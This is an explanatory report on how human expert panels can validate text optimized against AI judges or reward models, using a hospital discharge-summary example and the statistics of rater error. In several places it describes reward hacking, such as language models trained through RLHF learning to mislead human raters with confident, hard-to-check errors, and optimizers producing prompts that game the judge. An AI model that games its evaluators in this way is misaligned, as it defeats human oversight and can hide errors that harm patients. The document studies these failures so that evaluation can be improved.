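# Human expert panels as the final check on optimized text

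## Optimized text and the case for a human panel

Developers who build on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now often improve their products automatically. They choose a score, use software to search for whatever raises it, and keep the version that scores highest. The text this process produces is *optimized text*. Because the score is only a proxy for the quality they want, developers often finish by asking a panel of human experts whether the result is better, and they tend to treat the panel's answer as final.

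Suppose a hospital wants short summaries of its discharge letters, which tell a patient's other doctors what happened during a stay. The letters are long and uneven, and doctors often struggle to find the medication changes and follow-up recommendations in them, as *Tailoring Discharge Summaries to Health Care Providers’ Needs* explains. An engineer writes a one-line *prompt* instructing a language model to summarize each letter. A program then rewrites the prompt dozens of times. After each rewrite, a second language model, the *AI judge*, scores the new summaries from 1 to 5. Over a weekend, the average score rises from 3.4 to 4.3. On Monday, three doctors review twenty letters, each with one summary from the old prompt and one from the new, labeled A and B in random order. Each doctor picks the better summary without knowing which prompt produced it.

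In *DistillNote* (2025), an AI judge scored summaries of hospital admission notes for relevance, fabrication and usefulness in medical decisions. Two board-certified clinicians then used the same three criteria to compare unlabeled pairs of summaries for 18 notes.

### How text gets optimized

The hospital's program does *prompt optimization*, which searches for instructions that raise a model's score without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Clinical researchers used a version of this in *Do Physicians Know How to Prompt?* (2023), where a language model compared machine-written notes with reference notes, suggested changes to the prompt, and rewrote the prompt to include them.

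*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate optimizer of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto. At the hospital, the engineer would supply a starting prompt, a stack of letters and a way of scoring summaries. GEPA would then split the letters into a practice set and a validation set, score the starting prompt on every validation letter, and put it in a pool of candidates. Each round starts with one prompt from the pool. The summarizing model runs that prompt on a handful of practice letters, and GEPA collects the summaries, their scores and any written comments behind the scores, such as "omits the new dose of the blood thinner". Another language model receives all of this along with the current prompt, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a revised prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) calls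 the summarizing model the executor and the rewriting model the optimizer.

The executor now runs the revised prompt on the same handful of letters. If the average score improves, GEPA scores the revision on every validation letter and adds it to the pool. Otherwise, GEPA discards it. When the budget of runs is used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation letters.

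A search that starts each round from the best prompt so far can use its whole budget refining one idea. GEPA instead finds the prompts with the top score on each validation letter. It drops any prompt that another matches or beats on every letter, then picks at random from the rest, favoring prompts that lead on more letters. The remaining prompts form what economists call a Pareto frontier, which gives GEPA part of its name. A prompt that is mediocre on average but scores highest on psychiatric letters therefore stays in the pool.

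An optimized prompt can look very different from the original. Agrawal and colleagues show a starting prompt of one short sentence, asking for a search query, next to GEPA's version, which fills most of a page with headed sections, examples and a warning against merely paraphrasing the question. GEPA can also optimize the AI judge's own prompt. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) used it to bring an AI judge's marks closer to those of physicians. The score GEPA raised was one minus the gap between the two marks, with the gap measured as a fraction of the full scale.

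A simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*, changes neither the prompt nor the model. The model writes n answers to the same request, a judge scores them, and only the top-scoring answer is kept. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The highest-scoring summary out of sixteen may be the best, but it may also be the one the judge overrated most, and that risk grows with the number of summaries.

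*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, goes further and changes the model. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers also lower the score when the model drifts far from its starting point.

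A typical reward model gives each answer a single score. If two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so they don't measure whether either answer is good.

The reward model's number and the AI judge's mark are both *proxy scores*, easy measures that stand in for a quality that is hard to measure. They go wrong in somewhat different ways. A reward model combines many people's judgments, made in many contexts, into one number. An AI judge applies written criteria with no human involved in the scoring, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that anything optimized against it inherits that model's blind spots.

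### Why a rising score can mislead

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Goodhart's law* is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with this rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

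*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The mildest, *regressional* Goodhart, needs only an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. For example, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will pick some tall players who play badly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out a simple case in which the proxy score equals true quality plus random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The share of any extra score that reflects extra quality is then the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If quality and error vary equally, a summary that scores two points above average is expected to be one point better than average. The hospital therefore gets half the improvement that the judge's score indicates, but a higher score still means a better summary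 on average.

*Extremal* Goodhart can be worse. It occurs when the search leaves the range in which score and quality went together. Wang and colleagues describe how this usually happens. High scores go with good text early on, but strong optimization pushes the model toward outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from, where the score depends on surface features. For example, a judge that correctly scores a summary higher for including a follow-up date might keep raising the score as the summary fills with unnecessary dates.

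The other two mechanisms are *causal* and *adversarial*. In the causal mechanism, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. For example, careful writers may use headings, so headings and good summaries go together, but adding headings to a bad summary does not fix it. In the adversarial mechanism, a person or system works to satisfy the score instead of the goal behind it. Biddulph and Carroll found that GEPA can produce prompts quite openly designed to do this.

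Fresh test material does not solve the problem. GEPA's validation letters guard against *overfitting*, where a prompt works on the practice letters but fails on new ones. Lambert distinguishes this from *over-optimization*, where the model's score improves on new material too, but the score does not quite measure the right thing. The same AI judge marks the hospital's practice and validation letters, so gains that come from a flaw in the judge look like progress on both sets.

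Optimizing for a proxy does not always make the true goal worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, keep only the cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold, and ask what happens to the goal as the threshold rises. If the goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, the expected goal keeps rising, even though the proxy becomes useless for ranking the remaining cases. They call this outcome benign. They also construct a case in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. In that case, the expected goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. For best-of-n sampling, Khalaf and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions, expected true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. There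 may well be a best n, but the proxy score keeps rising both before and after it.

So the score could have risen from 3.4 to 4.3 whether the summaries got better, stayed the same, or got worse. To find out which happened, the hospital needs a measurement that the optimizer was not raising.

### What the panel does

For most developers that measurement is human judgment. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists "Gold standard quality" among the strengths of human graders. It also calls them slow and expensive, and gives them the task of calibrating AI judges.

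An expert panel follows a set procedure. *Blinding* hides the source of each text from the raters, so that enthusiasm for the new system, or dislike of it, cannot influence their votes. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) describes an elaborate example. A specialist wrote thirteen questions, setting aside three for tuning the prompt and leaving ten for the evaluation. Ten specialists judged summaries by colleagues and by language models without knowing the source of each, and each specialist skipped the topic they had written about. They also guessed which summaries a person had written, which tests whether the blinding worked.

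Random order keeps reading order from skewing the comparison. If the new summary always came second, raters who tend to favor whatever they read last could make it look better than it is. Raters also need the source material, because they can't spot an omission in a summary without knowing what the source contains. In *Use of Open-Source Large Language Models for Automatic Synthesis*, three doctors read all of a patient's original imaging reports in date order before reading the summaries, which were labeled A, B and C.

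Raters can judge texts in two ways. With a *rubric*, the rater scores each criterion separately, and someone then adds up the points. The headache specialists scored correctness, completeness, conciseness and clinical utility from 1 to 10. A rubric shows where a text falls short, but a plain sum lets two points of conciseness make up for two points of correctness, even though most patients would care more about correctness. In a *pairwise comparison*, the rater says which of two texts is better. This lets the expert decide how much each criterion matters, but it can't show that both texts are bad. Panels often combine the two methods. The headache specialists also ranked the summaries, and the clinicians in *DistillNote* made a separate pairwise choice for each criterion.

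Finally, the hospital needs a rule for combining the votes. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* takes the physicians' reconciled score as the truth where there is one, and the mean of their scores where there is not. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* sorts letters by whether both, one or neither of their two reviewers trusted them. Different rules can produce different results from the same votes. If two of the hospital's doctors prefer the new summary and one prefers the old, a majority rule counts a win for the new prompt, while a unanimity rule counts no win for either. The hospital should therefore choose its rule before anyone votes.

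### The argument in five premises

The case for letting the panel decide seems obvious enough that people rarely spell it out. It needs five premises:

1. The considered verdict of competent people is the quality wanted, or at least tracks it.
2. These raters are competent.
3. They agree with one another enough to give a result.
4. Optimization has not changed how often they err.
5. The developers can afford enough verdicts to tell a gain from chance.

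If all five hold, the panel's verdict settles whether the new text is better. The report tests them in this order.

The first premise depends on the word "considered". In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish what developers truly want, the ratings people give in practice, and the easily obtained score that imitates those ratings. Establishing what developers want, they write, typically requires experts with no time limit, often several working together. Ratings in practice usually come from individuals in a hurry. Three doctors with twenty letters to rate and a ward round at ten may give hurried ratings, which the hospital then treats as considered ones.

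In the second premise, competence means competence at this particular task. A general practitioner, a surgeon and an intensive care doctor look for different things in a discharge letter, so an excellent surgeon may be a poor judge of a summary meant for general practitioners. This also matters for the third premise, because three good doctors who want different summaries will split their votes even though none of them is mistaken.

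The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. Panels make errors, but a comparison can still be valid if they make them at the same rate on old and new text. Suppose the old and new prompts each produce 60 sound summaries out of every 100, and the doctors approve all the sound ones. They also approve 8 of the 40 faulty summaries from the old prompt, a *false positive rate* of 20 percent, which brings the total approved to 68. If the new prompt's faults are harder to see and the doctors approve 18 of its 40 faulty summaries, the total rises to 78, even though no more of the summaries are sound.

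Wen and colleagues give a reason to expect text optimized through RLHF to fool people as well as the reward model. The reward model learns from human ratings, so it picks up human weaknesses, such as a preference for confident or wordy answers, and text that exploits those weaknesses in the reward model may also exploit them in people. Wen and colleagues also give a reason for doubt. The model in training receives the proxy score directly and never receives human judgments, so fooling people is harder than fooling the reward model, and plenty of high-scoring text looks plainly bad to a human reader. Experiments are needed to determine which tendency is stronger.

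The fifth premise is that a small number of comparisons can produce a apparent preference by chance. If one doctor prefers the new summary for twelve letters out of twenty, that is only weak evidence that the new summary is better, because a fair coin gives twelve or more heads in twenty tosses about one time in four.

The premises also differ in whether the hospital can tell when they fail. If the panel splits evenly or reads too few letters, the hospital can see from the votes that it has no clear answer. If the doctors are the wrong judges, or the new prompt has made errors harder to catch, the result may be wrong even when the vote is large and lopsided.

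## What makes a human verdict a gold standard

A panel's vote can be wrong only if something other than the vote determines which text is better, and the first premise leaves open whether anything does. If the quality wanted is simply the considered verdict of competent people, the panel has nothing to get wrong. If the verdict only measures that quality, the hospital needs to know how large the panel's errors are.

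### Definition, evidence and convention

People call a human verdict a *gold standard* for different reasons. Sometimes the verdict defines the quality being judged. Many would say, for example, that a story is good if attentive readers find it good. Sometimes the verdict is evidence of a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program gives the right output. And sometimes it is just the best measure available, and a profession has agreed to rely on it.

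When programmers read a program's code and approve it, their verdict is evidence that the program works, but it can be wrong, and running the program may show that. Developers usually check with *unit tests*, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. People still supply part of the standard, because they write the tests. The programming problems that Wen and colleagues used come with 34 unit tests on average, written by people with no time limit. A program counted as correct if it passed them all, though it could still fail on an input nobody thought to test. Their other task was answering questions about long passages, where the correct answer was whatever three to five people had settled on without a time limit. On that task, Wen and colleagues were therefore checking hurried human verdicts against unhurried ones.

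Whether a case cited in a legal memo exists is a fact, as is the filing deadline, but the strength of the memo's argument is much harder to establish independently. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. They explain that court results would not settle how good the work is, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts or a judge's preferences, and a weak one can win when the law clearly favors its side. They add that every method of scoring legal work is itself a definition of quality, so no neutral standard exists for choosing between methods. Experienced lawyers' opinion is the standard by convention, because nothing better is available. A panel can still be wrong, as when it praises a memo built on an invented case, and its members would admit the mistake once someone looked the case up.

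The claim that the verdict defines the quality sounds most plausible for short stories. If careful readers prefer one story to another, it is hard to say what fact could prove them wrong. But a panel can still misapply its own standard. Its members may have skimmed, or they may lack the relevant expertise, as crime novelists might when judging a story for seven-year-olds. They might also vote differently a week later. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they want from AI with what they reward, notes that some variation in ratings may reflect judgments that change between occasions.

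In the hospital's summaries, the dose of a blood thinner is a fact, the right amount of detail is largely professional convention, and whether the summary is pleasant to read is up to the reader. A doctor who picks summary B casts a single vote on all three. The panel can be wrong about the facts, and those are the errors that can hurt a patient.

Medical researchers have long had to work with unreliable standards. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) uses *reference standard* for any benchmark used to check a new test, and *gold standard* only for a benchmark that never errs. Most conditions have no error-free test, as *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) points out, so researchers often ask a panel of experts to decide who has the disease. AI developers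 use panels for much the same reason. But the 2019 paper lists panel diagnosis among the methods for working *without* a gold standard, which seems to me more accurate than calling a panel's verdict a gold standard.

### What an error-prone panel reports

Suppose a share *c* of the texts is correct. The panel approves a share *T* of the correct ones, called the true positive rate or *sensitivity*, and a share *F* of the wrong ones, the false positive rate. Its overall approval rate is then

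approval = cT + (1 − c)F

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges and take human verdicts as the truth. The same algebra applies when the error-prone judge is human.

An approval rate can therefore be higher or lower than the share of texts that are correct. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. Its approval rate overstates accuracy when fewer than 75 percent of answers are right, and understates it when more are.

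Developers usually care more about the change than the level. If T and F are the same before and after optimization, the change in approval is (T − F) times the change in c. With T at 80 percent and F at 45 percent, a real gain of ten points in correctness raises approval by only 3.5 points. The measured gain is smaller than the real one, but it has the same sign as long as T is larger than F. The same is true in clinical trials. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that errors in recording who responded pull the result toward no effect when they are equally common in both arms. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives a similar rule for population studies, with some exceptions.

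This is the best argument for trusting a fallible panel, and it depends entirely on T and F staying put. If they move, the change in approval becomes

(T₂ − F₂)Δc + c₁ΔT + (1 − c₁)ΔF

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mean before and after optimization, and Δ means the change between them. The two added terms have nothing to do with whether the text improved. The following table shows what they can do, with T fixed at 80 percent throughout.

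| Version of the text | Correct (c) | Wrong texts approved (F) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 45% | 62.5% |
| Better, same error rates | 60% | 45% | 66% |
| No better, errors harder to see | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Worse, errors harder to see | 40% | 70% | 74% |

A version no better than the original gains 12.5 points of approval, and a clearly worse one gains 11.5, more than three times the gain of the version that really improved. These numbers are plausible, since Wen and colleagues measured a rise in the false positive rate from 46.7 to 70.2 percent on one of their question-answering tests.

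More raters would not fix this. As EFSA puts it, a systematic error remains even in an infinitely large study, so a bigger panel would only report the wrong answer with more confidence. The error can also make the new version look worse than it is. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated studies that detected 97.5 percent of cases in one group and 92.5 percent in the other. The estimated odds ratio was 9 percent too high or 4 percent too low, depending on which group had the better detection. An optimizer that made summaries more hesitant could likewise lower T and hide a real improvement.

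The equation also covers pairwise comparisons. Let c be the share of pairs in which the new prompt's summary really is better, T the chance that the panel picks it when it is better, and F the chance that the panel picks it when it is worse. With c at 50 percent, T at 80 and F at 20, the new prompt wins half the comparisons, which matches c. If a more polished style raises T to 90 and F to 40, the prompt wins 65 percent, even though c hasn't changed. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because the doctors are responding to the text itself.

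F can rise without the text becoming more deceptive, because it is an average over all kinds of mistakes, and some are easier to spot than others. Suppose that out of 100 summaries, 50 are sound, 30 have obvious errors that doctors approve 10 percent of the time, and 20 have subtle errors that they approve 80 percent of the time. F is 38 percent. If a new prompt fixes 20 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, F rises to about 57 percent, although the doctors are as good as before at spotting each kind of error. In medicine this is the *spectrum effect*. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes how a test's performance varies with the group of people it is used on. In this example approval rises by 14 points and true quality by 20, so the panel still gets the direction right. But anyone who assumed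 that F had stayed at 38 percent would overestimate the gain.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Wording alone can change how many errors people catch. The best-known demonstration, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), used language models that are now several generations old. The researchers had the models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some requests they added an instruction, hidden from the raters, to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and unsure. Crowd raters then marked each output for several kinds of error, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

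The crowd raters missed factual errors, especially when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious text than in ordinary outputs, while the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. Anyone who relied on the crowd would have wrongly concluded that the cautious instruction made the models less accurate.

This evidence is weakened by the fact that the people who proposed the hypothesis also supplied the "expert" labels, which they describe as not strictly unbiased. Still, I think the direction of the effect is believable, and the experiment matters for prompt optimization because the whole effect came from one added sentence. If an AI judge favors confident answers, a prompt optimizer could easily produce a similar sentence.

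Hosking and colleagues also had a separate group of raters score each output from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source lowered it much less. So raters giving an overall score can overlook a mistake they would flag if asked about it. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this can't show whether confidence raised the scores or good text seemed more confident.

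The later paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* cites the assertiveness finding along with evidence that people prefer answers that agree with them and that automatic evaluators built to mimic people favor long ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models and AI judges, using answers altered to be vaguer, more flattering or heavier on jargon. Both kinds of automatic scorer favored vagueness much more than people did, while reward models favored agreeable answers about as much as people did. Human readers therefore have a fair chance of objecting if an optimizer fills the text with vague claims, but if the optimizer makes the text more agreeable, they may well like it for the same reason the reward model scored it highly.

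### Known-answer items

The developers can solve this by measuring T and F instead of assuming them. They need *known-answer items*, texts that someone has established as right or wrong by other means. They mix these, unmarked, into the texts the panel reviews, then count how many of the right ones and how many of the wrong ones the panel approves. At the hospital, a pharmacist could establish the answers by comparing every drug and dose in a random sample of summaries with the prescribing record.

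The items have to come from both prompts. With T and F in hand, anyone can turn the approval equation around and recover the share of correct texts:

c = (approval − F) / (T − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. In the third row of the table, approval is 75 percent, and the right error rates give (75 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 50 percent correct. If the hospital instead reuses the F of 45 percent that it measured on the old prompt, it gets 30/35, or about 86 percent, which looks like a large improvement even though there was none.

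*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar case, in a test comparing two language models on biology exam questions with known answers. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but two AI judges, which were much worse at marking that model's answers than its rival's, put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. With separate error rates for each model, the same correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its margins of error were too wide to be useful. Another method that used separate checks got the direction right but overestimated the gap. The same arithmetic applies to doctors, although the specific figures don't, because they come from AI judges.

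Researchers do apply error rates measured on one population to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to decide which pairs of peer-review comments were similar. It measured the classifier's error rates on pairs that included AI-written reviews, applied them to pairs of human reviews as well, and called the assumption that they carried over "plausible but untested". The assumption may be reasonable in that case. Lee and colleagues show that a correction based on a judge's error rates remains valid on new material as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. That is a poor assumption for optimized text, which was selected for whatever raised a score, including possibly qualities other than correctness.

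Ordinary quality checks don't show whether raters can catch factual errors. Hosking and colleagues included "distractor" items, in which one of the two outputs on screen answered a different request. Raters marked the misplaced output lower more than 97 percent of the time, so they were clearly paying attention. But raters recruited for the same project missed factual errors in assertive text. Planted mistakes have a similar drawback, because a dose that an engineer changes by hand may be easier to notice than the errors left after hundreds of rounds of optimization. The wrong items used to test raters should therefore be ones the system produced itself.

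The number of items matters too. If the pharmacist finds 40 faulty summaries from a prompt and the doctors approve 18, the measured F is 45 percent, but the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. When T and F are close together, small errors in measuring approval also cause large errors in the estimate of c. In the third row of the table, measuring approval at 77 percent instead of 75 moves the estimate from 50 percent to 70.

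If the pharmacist has checked a random sample of summaries from each prompt, the hospital already has a direct estimate of how many are correct. The doctors' votes can make that estimate more precise if the doctors are good at spotting errors. Otherwise, the hospital should give their votes little weight and rely on the checked sample, as the better method in Fiedler's comparison does automatically. The panel should therefore not be the final check on questions of fact where a direct check exists. Its verdict matters more on whether a summary is clear, well organized and useful, which the pharmacist's check doesn't measure.

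### When nobody knows the answer

Many texts have no answer key, but they usually contain parts that someone can check. A clerk can look up every case in a memo and every date in a chronology. These checks give an error rate for those parts, and a panel that approves memos with invented cases probably deserves less trust on the memos' arguments too.

Another option is to build differences in quality into the texts. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang and colleagues prompted a language model to write legal work at three intended levels of quality, after an attorney with over 30 years of experience judged such differences realistic. They then tested whether lawyers' verdicts recovered the intended order. Pairwise comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with that order, where 1 is a perfect match, while rubric scores from the same pool of lawyers had a correlation of only 0.15. A test like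 this can show that a way of collecting verdicts works badly even if nobody knows the right verdict on any single memo. But the weaknesses in these texts were introduced on purpose, so a panel could pass the test and still miss the weaknesses that optimization tends to leave behind.

Letting raters say they are unsure may also help. Researchers often make expert panels give a yes or no for every patient. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues used simulations in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers* (2018) to show that this can distort the measured accuracy of the test under study.

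The most ambitious approach tries to infer the truth from the votes alone, without anyone having to know which items are sound. Statisticians call it *latent class analysis* because the true class of each item is latent, or hidden. Suppose three doctors each approve or reject the same summaries. Their votes can form eight patterns, from three approvals to three rejections. The seven unknowns are the share of sound summaries and each doctor's T and F. The frequencies of the eight patterns must add up to 100 percent, so only seven of them are independent, which is just enough to solve for the unknowns.

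The calculation works only if the doctors' errors are independent, meaning that once you know whether a summary is sound, one doctor's vote gives no further hint about another's. Any agreement beyond chance must then come from whether the summary is sound. Suppose each doctor approves half of the faulty summaries. All three approve the same faulty summary one time in eight if they err independently, but one time in two if the same polished half fools them all. The calculation counts those unanimous approvals as signs of sound summaries. If the doctors always vote alike, it estimates that all three are perfect.

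Shared errors are common in medicine. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, give two reasons: severe cases are easier for every test to detect, and tests that work in the same way tend to fail in the same way. Both apply to a panel of doctors, since every doctor catches a glaring mistake and those with similar training may overlook the same subtle one. Optimization probably makes shared errors more common, because every rater reads the same text, including any feature that makes a mistake hard to see.

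Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests each, two of which shared errors among people with the disease. Analysis that assumed independence typically overstated the sensitivity of those two tests by about 9 percentage points, and in some settings by close to 40. It also made the other two tests look less accurate than they were. On a panel, the same analysis would overrate doctors who make the same mistakes and underrate a doctor who doesn't share them.

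You can't reliably detect the problem from the votes either. In the same simulations, a standard check for shared errors picked out the linked pair 12.1 percent of the time and wrongly flagged the two unlinked tests 64.9 percent of the time. More elaborate models allow for shared errors, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that rival versions can all fit the data well and still give different estimates of the tests' accuracy. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, got promising but uneven results from a little-used kind of model when they specified which tests were linked. When they didn't, it did reasonably well in simple cases but had problems in complicated ones.

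These problems don't justify going back to treating one standard as perfect, which also produced substantial bias when Keddie and colleagues tried it. Their example suggests looking for help from a check that works differently from the others. To diagnose melioidosis, a bacterial infection, doctors have four blood tests that all detect antibodies, and a culture, which tries to grow the bacterium itself. The culture misses many cases, but there is little reason to expect it to miss them for the same reasons as the blood tests. For a legal memo, the closest equivalent may be a clerk who looks up the cases without reading the argument.

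## Crowd raters and experts

The second premise is that the raters are competent at the task they are given. Seniority is a poor guide to this, because a clerk who looks up the cited cases may catch an invented one that a senior partner misses.

### What makes a rater an expert

Credentials are the easiest thing to check. A medical license or a writing degree shows that a profession has accepted someone, usually for doing the work. Judging other people's work is a related but slightly different skill.

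Clear rating instructions can matter as much as credentials. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 published political science studies, deciding for example whether a passage concerned fiscal policy. The three are doctoral students who don't specialize in all 14 topics. For parts of two studies they recruited subject specialists, and found no systematic sign that the specialists disagreed with the students more than they disagreed among themselves. On one task where the students agreed poorly, they rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, then reclassified the same texts. Agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise may have come from the students having written the new rules themselves. Still, if a hospital's doctors keep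 disagreeing about what counts as "useful", defining the word might help more than finding more eminent doctors.

Even well-qualified raters need enough time and the source documents. The best evidence of their competence is a record of correct judgments on the same kind of text, such as a doctor's results on the pharmacist's known-answer items, but researchers seldom report one. Often the "experts" are the researchers themselves, as in the study by Hosking and colleagues, and the same risk of bias applies.

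### Two panels, one set of summaries

SummEval, a public 2021 collection of machine-written news summaries, shows how much the choice of raters can matter. Sixteen systems each summarized the same 100 articles, and three experts and five crowd raters scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The SummEval paper reports almost no correlation between the experts' average scores and the crowd raters' average scores.

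Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined what this means for an AI judge, a language model with 32 billion parameters, or weights. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' averages, depending on the quality scored, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. A developer would therefore consider the judge decent if they checked it against the experts and reject it if they checked it against the crowd, though in either case they could truthfully report that they had compared it with human ratings.

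The judge's weakness doesn't explain the gap. As Narayanan increased the judge model's size from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053. The experts' average scores predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did.

Each crowd rater's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd raters weren't clicking at random. In the first round, when nobody could see anyone else's scores, the crowd raters agreed slightly more than the experts did. The experts then rated again with their colleagues' first scores in view, and their agreement rose well above the crowd's.

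Statisticians call this kind of consistency *reliability*. For coherence, Narayanan estimates that a second expert panel's averages would correlate at 0.79 with the first's if the panels were the same size, and a second crowd panel's at 0.83, both good by the usual standards. But reliability doesn't establish *validity*, which is whether the scores measure the quality people want to know about. Suppose the hospital's three doctors, without realizing it, score each summary by how complicated the patient's case is. They will agree closely, but the old and new summaries of any one letter will get the same score.

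Something like this seems to have happened with the SummEval crowd. Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in scores was associated with the system that wrote the summary. It was 18 to 34 percent for the experts but about 1 percent for the crowd, which is what chance alone would produce with 16 systems. The crowd's scores did vary with the source article more than chance would explain. The crowd was responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, so its scores could not show which system was best.

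Narayanan tested a few explanations for the mismatch. One was that crowd raters let a general impression color all four scores, but their overall scores barely matched the experts' either, with a correlation of 0.068. Summary length was also almost unrelated to the crowd's scores. The cause remains unknown, and it may be the procedure rather than the raters, because the experts had a second round in which they could see their colleagues' scores and the crowd did not. The crowd raters had passed a screening, spoke English as a first language and earned an average of 12 dollars an hour. Narayanan warns that the result doesn't prove that crowd work is poor or show that the experts were right. The result also comes from only one data set, one family of models and one prompt.

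The crowd's scores were no use for choosing between systems, though, whatever they measured. A developer who compared an old and a new prompt using a panel like this would probably find no difference and conclude that optimization had achieved nothing. The hospital can guard against this with a check similar to the one in *JudgmentBench*, by adding some deliberately bad summaries and confirming that the doctors score them lower.

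### Same scale, different raters

SummEval can't separate the effect of the raters from that of the procedure. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) came closer by having crowd raters and professional translators use the same scale from 0 to 6. Both groups scored translations of texts from an annual machine translation competition, with ten sets for English to German and ten for Chinese to English. Some sets were by machines and some by people, and raters had the source text and the rest of the document on screen.

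For English to German, the professionals' average scores ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, while the crowd's ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31. The crowd ranked two ordinary human translations highest, but it ranked a third, which linguists had reworded as freely as they could, below two of the machines. The professionals ranked that third version above every machine. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the view that crowd raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. For Chinese to English, the crowd gave its top score to a machine, while the professionals ranked both human translations first.

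Another group of professionals used a much slower method, marking every error and its severity, and ranked the systems in mostly the same order as the professionals who used the simple scale. In this case, the choice of rater affected the ranking more than the choice of method did. The comparison is slightly uneven, because each passage got three professional ratings and only one from the crowd. Freitag and colleagues also use the error-marking professionals as the benchmark, so the agreement between the two professional groups partly reflects their shared profession. Raters with relevant backgrounds didn't always reach the same result. In the competition's official English-to-German ratings, a mix of researchers and translators ranked the freely reworded version last of ten.

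Crowd raters can also stop being competent judges as the text improves. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd raters used older translation systems, so their findings may not apply to better ones. This is another case of the spectrum effect, because once a better system has removed the garbled sentences that anyone can spot, the remaining errors are more likely to require training to notice.

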